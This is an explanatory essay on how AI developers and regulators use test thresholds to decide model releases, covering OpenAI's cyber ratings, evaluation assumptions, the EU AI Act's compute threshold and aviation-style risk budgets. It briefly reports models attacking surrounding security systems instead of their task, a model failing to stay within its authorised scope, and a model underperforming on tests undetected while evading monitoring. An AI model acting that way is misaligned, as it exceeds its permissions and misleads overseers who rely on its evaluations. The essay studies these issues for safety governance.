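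The release depended on another set of scores. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built tests, based on the Hugging Face incident, that gave a model the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI concluded that its safeguards, including monitors and limited access to the most advanced cyber functions, were good enough. The framework contains no figure for "sufficiently minimize", so outsiders cannot check whether a refusal rate of 80% would have been too low.

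By November, a Critical rating mostly determined who could use a model. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* describes a model built to find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI released it to a small group of vetted customers. The model helped the company's researchers find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser. Defenders have to find flaws before they can fix them, so banning every Critical model would also have had a drawback.

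### A model that failed

Test results stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned for October 2026. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that it had held the model back to meet its safety standards.

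The rating of GPT-6 Astra concerned the model's capabilities, but the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was its behavior. A model can be very good at breaking into computers and still be safe to sell if it reliably stays where it is told to. GPT-6.1 Astra apparently did not do so reliably, which was reason enough to hold it back.

The decision is good evidence that test results can outweigh a company's commercial interest in a launch, but weaker evidence that a rule caused it. OpenAI had just had several months of incidents involving its own agents, and a cautious management might have stopped the model even if the framework had not required it. To judge whether a rule was decisive, an outsider would need to know what result OpenAI had required in advance, and whether it had released any earlier model that fell short of that result.

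### Whether the published results support the conclusions

Critics accept that companies run many tests but often deny that the results justify the companies' conclusions. A company may report a model's score and declare the model safe without stating what score would have led to the opposite conclusion, so readers cannot tell whether any result would have changed it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that the framework does not specify how sure OpenAI must be that the risk is low, and so does not commit the company to much.

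Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe what a developer has to assume when it infers from poor test results that a model is safe. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI. For a model that already exists, they identify three assumptions:

- Evaluators have thought of all the ways in which the model could cause the harm.
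- A model that fails the test task would also fail the dangerous task.
- Evaluators have drawn out the model's full ability.

The middle assumption is demanding. A model that fails to predict how viral shells behave can be ruled out as a source of help with a new biological weapon only if such help requires that skill. If the model could help in another way, a low score is falsely reassuring. A high score is easier to interpret when the test closely resembles the danger, as with Astra's attack on a real browser.

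It is also hard to draw out a model's full ability. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then changed it to about 0.72 after allowing the model several attempts instead of one. Criminals can usually make several attempts too. Barnett and Thiergart think that, for misuse, evaluators may be able to justify assuming they have drawn out a model's full ability, for example by testing a version without safety training that criminals cannot get. They think this is much harder to justify for a model acting on its own, which might find methods that no evaluator knows or deliberately underperform. OpenAI has since found that Astra could underperform on tests without being caught when researchers pushed it to evade monitoring. A test also gives weaker evidence if the model recognises it, because the model may behave differently elsewhere.

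Developers also forecast what their next models will be able to do, which requires further assumptions. They look for an easier "precursor" ability and plan to stop when it appears. This works only if the precursor always comes first, and early enough for someone to notice it. Barnett and Thiergart point out that two abilities may arise together if both depend on a third.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions, justify them to outside experts, and stop development if a justification is inadequate. This puts the whole burden of proof on the developer. Barnett and Thiergart themselves believe that many of the assumptions cannot be justified at present, so applying the rule to every advanced model would stop useful models along with dangerous ones. The rule is easier to defend for models that have already come close to a threshold, where a mistake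 would be worse and ignorance is a weaker excuse.

OpenAI's reporting on Astra answers some of the criticism. It gives a threshold for each biological test and explains where it came from, counts refusals as successes, and includes Irregular's unfavourable evidence about hardened targets. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. In November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, including METR, would begin assessing its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement covers conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. It should help outsiders check facts about the tests, but they will still need a stated standard to judge whether what OpenAI accepted as "good enough"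 was adequate.

### What European law does with a number

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Providers must state that level and the metrics used in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't set a minimum score or specify a metric. A provider could report accuracy for a system whose users mainly need to know its recall, though the provider would have to defend this choice as appropriate to the system's purpose. These duties are not yet in force. According to *The National Law Review*, a July 2026 amendment moved their start dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

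For general-purpose models, Article 51 does contain a number. The law presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic. A common estimate of training compute is

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 200 billion parameters, the total would be well above it.

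The compute figure is a poor measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing. But a company can calculate it before training begins and would find it hard to fake. The threshold also puts the burden of proof on the developer, because a model above it stays classified as posing systemic risk unless the developer persuades the European Commission that the model is an exception. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold too, using criteria that include benchmarks. Classification gives the developer duties such as testing the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents, but does not ban the model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* ties the company's own procedures to this class of model and to California's law on frontier AI.

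Using compute to decide which developers must do more testing is sensible. If the threshold is slightly wrong, developers of some harmless models do extra paperwork, and developers of a few risky ones avoid it until the Commission notices. Using the same threshold to forbid a release would be much harder to justify.

### Tests without an agreed standard

In *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (*Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, 2026), Abdu and Jacobs object that governments and companies treat AI evaluations as technical standards. They define a technical standard as a way of doing something that experts have agreed on through a recognised procedure. In most fields, people settle the standard first and then use evaluations to check whether a product meets it. They argue that in AI, evaluations came first and have replaced expert agreement. Companies can choose among many competing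 tests, and by designing tests for child safety or election misinformation they present themselves as experts on those subjects.

The charge applies only partly to OpenAI's cyber threshold. The company had published its definition of Critical more than a year before it tested Astra, so it did not set the threshold to suit the result, and it applied the definition against its own short-term interest. But OpenAI wrote the definition, chose the tests and judged the safeguards itself, so the people who might suffer from an attack had no say.

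Abdu and Jacobs discuss testimony to the US Senate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who compared AI with aeroplanes and cars. He said the science of testing AI was in its infancy and asked senators to fund it. Abdu and Jacobs read this as a case for delaying regulation. Amodei seems right about the state of the science, but one could equally conclude that companies with immature tests should have to meet a stricter burden of proof before they release anything.

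Aviation shows what an agreed standard would add. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance for large aeroplanes starts from past experience, in which serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours. About a tenth of them came from failures in the aircraft's systems. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, and assumed that a large aeroplane has about 100 possible failures that could destroy it. Each failure therefore gets an allowance of

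(1 / 1,000,000) × (1 / 10) × (1 / 100) = 1 in a billion per flight hour

The figure of 100 is a guess at a round number, and the acceptable accident rate is a value judgement. But both are public, so a manufacturer knows what it has to show.

No aircraft manufacturer can show by test flights alone that a catastrophic failure will happen less than once in a billion flight hours, since that would take about three billion hours without a failure. Engineers instead calculate the risk from the parts. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Engineers must also look for any single cause that could disable both pumps. This method doesn't work for software errors, so regulators require stricter development and checking for software that matters more to safety.

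Governments could start the same way for AI, by agreeing on a tolerable risk, such as a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that somebody uses AI to kill thousands of people. If there were ten leading models, each with ten possible routes to such a disaster, the limit for each route would be 1 in 100,000 per year. With 100 serious attempts a year on each route, the limit for each attempt would be 1 in 10 million. No current test can measure a probability that small, and AI safeguards don't fail independently, as well-separated pumps do, because one clever attacker may defeat several at once. The calculation would still be useful, because a company would have to say how much of the required safety comes from refusals, monitoring and limited access, and how much is guesswork.

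### Fixed lines or case-by-case judgement

With a fixed threshold, everyone knows in advance what will happen, and a manager who wants to launch a failing model has to break the rule openly. But a fixed threshold also leads to different decisions about almost identical models. On the 108 questions about published protocols, a score near 54% has a standard error of about five points, so models scoring 53% and 55% may be equally able. If release depends only on the threshold, it becomes a target for developers, with the same temptations as a leaderboard. A threshold set years ago may also block a model that would help defenders more than attackers.

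Judgement can take all this into account, but it is easier to bend than a fixed threshold. OpenAI combines the two. Its thresholds are only indicative, and a group of senior staff weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders then decide, with oversight from a board committee. OpenAI's framework also lets it lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker ones. It may do so only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. A manager could sincerely use this clause to avoid a pointless sacrifice, but a less sincere one could almost always find a rival to cite as justification.

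Anthropic has moved further towards using judgement. Its Responsible Scaling Policy once included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, but Semafor reported that version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped it. The new version relies on risk reports, in which the company argues for its estimate of how much risk its models pose. A written argument can cover more than a score, including how a model's abilities and safeguards interact. But readers have to judge each argument separately, and the company that wrote it wants to release the model.

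The most defensible arrangement combines fixed thresholds with judgement. A fixed threshold should determine when a company must stop and justify a launch, because the pressure to launch is strongest then. Someone who doesn't profit from the launch should judge whether the justification succeeds. If the company overrules its own threshold, it should publish the reasons.

### What past decisions could show

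Only a record of past decisions could establish whether fixed thresholds or judgement work better. Before testing each model, companies would have to register the tests, the thresholds and the planned response. They would then have to publish the scores, the decision and any departure from the plan. A year later, independent reviewers would record whether the model turned out to have a dangerous ability that the tests had missed, whether the safeguards failed, and any losses caused by delay. They would have to include models that were never released; otherwise they would miss successful decisions to stop a release.

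Such a comparison would take a long time. Suppose companies miss a dangerous ability in 20% of cases when they rely on judgement and in 10% when they use fixed lines. Researchers would need about 200 decisions made by each method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If twelve companies each made four such decisions a year, divided equally between the two methods, this would take more than eight years. The comparison could also be biased, because the companies would choose their own methods. If the more careful ones preferred fixed lines, the lines would look better than they are.

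Cases where the two methods disagree could be informative sooner. If companies repeatedly released models that had crossed a threshold, and reviewers later found that the safeguards had failed, that would be a strong reason to make the thresholds binding. If reviewers kept finding that the thresholds had blocked harmless models while experts correctly predicted which ones were dangerous, that would be a good reason to give the experts more discretion.
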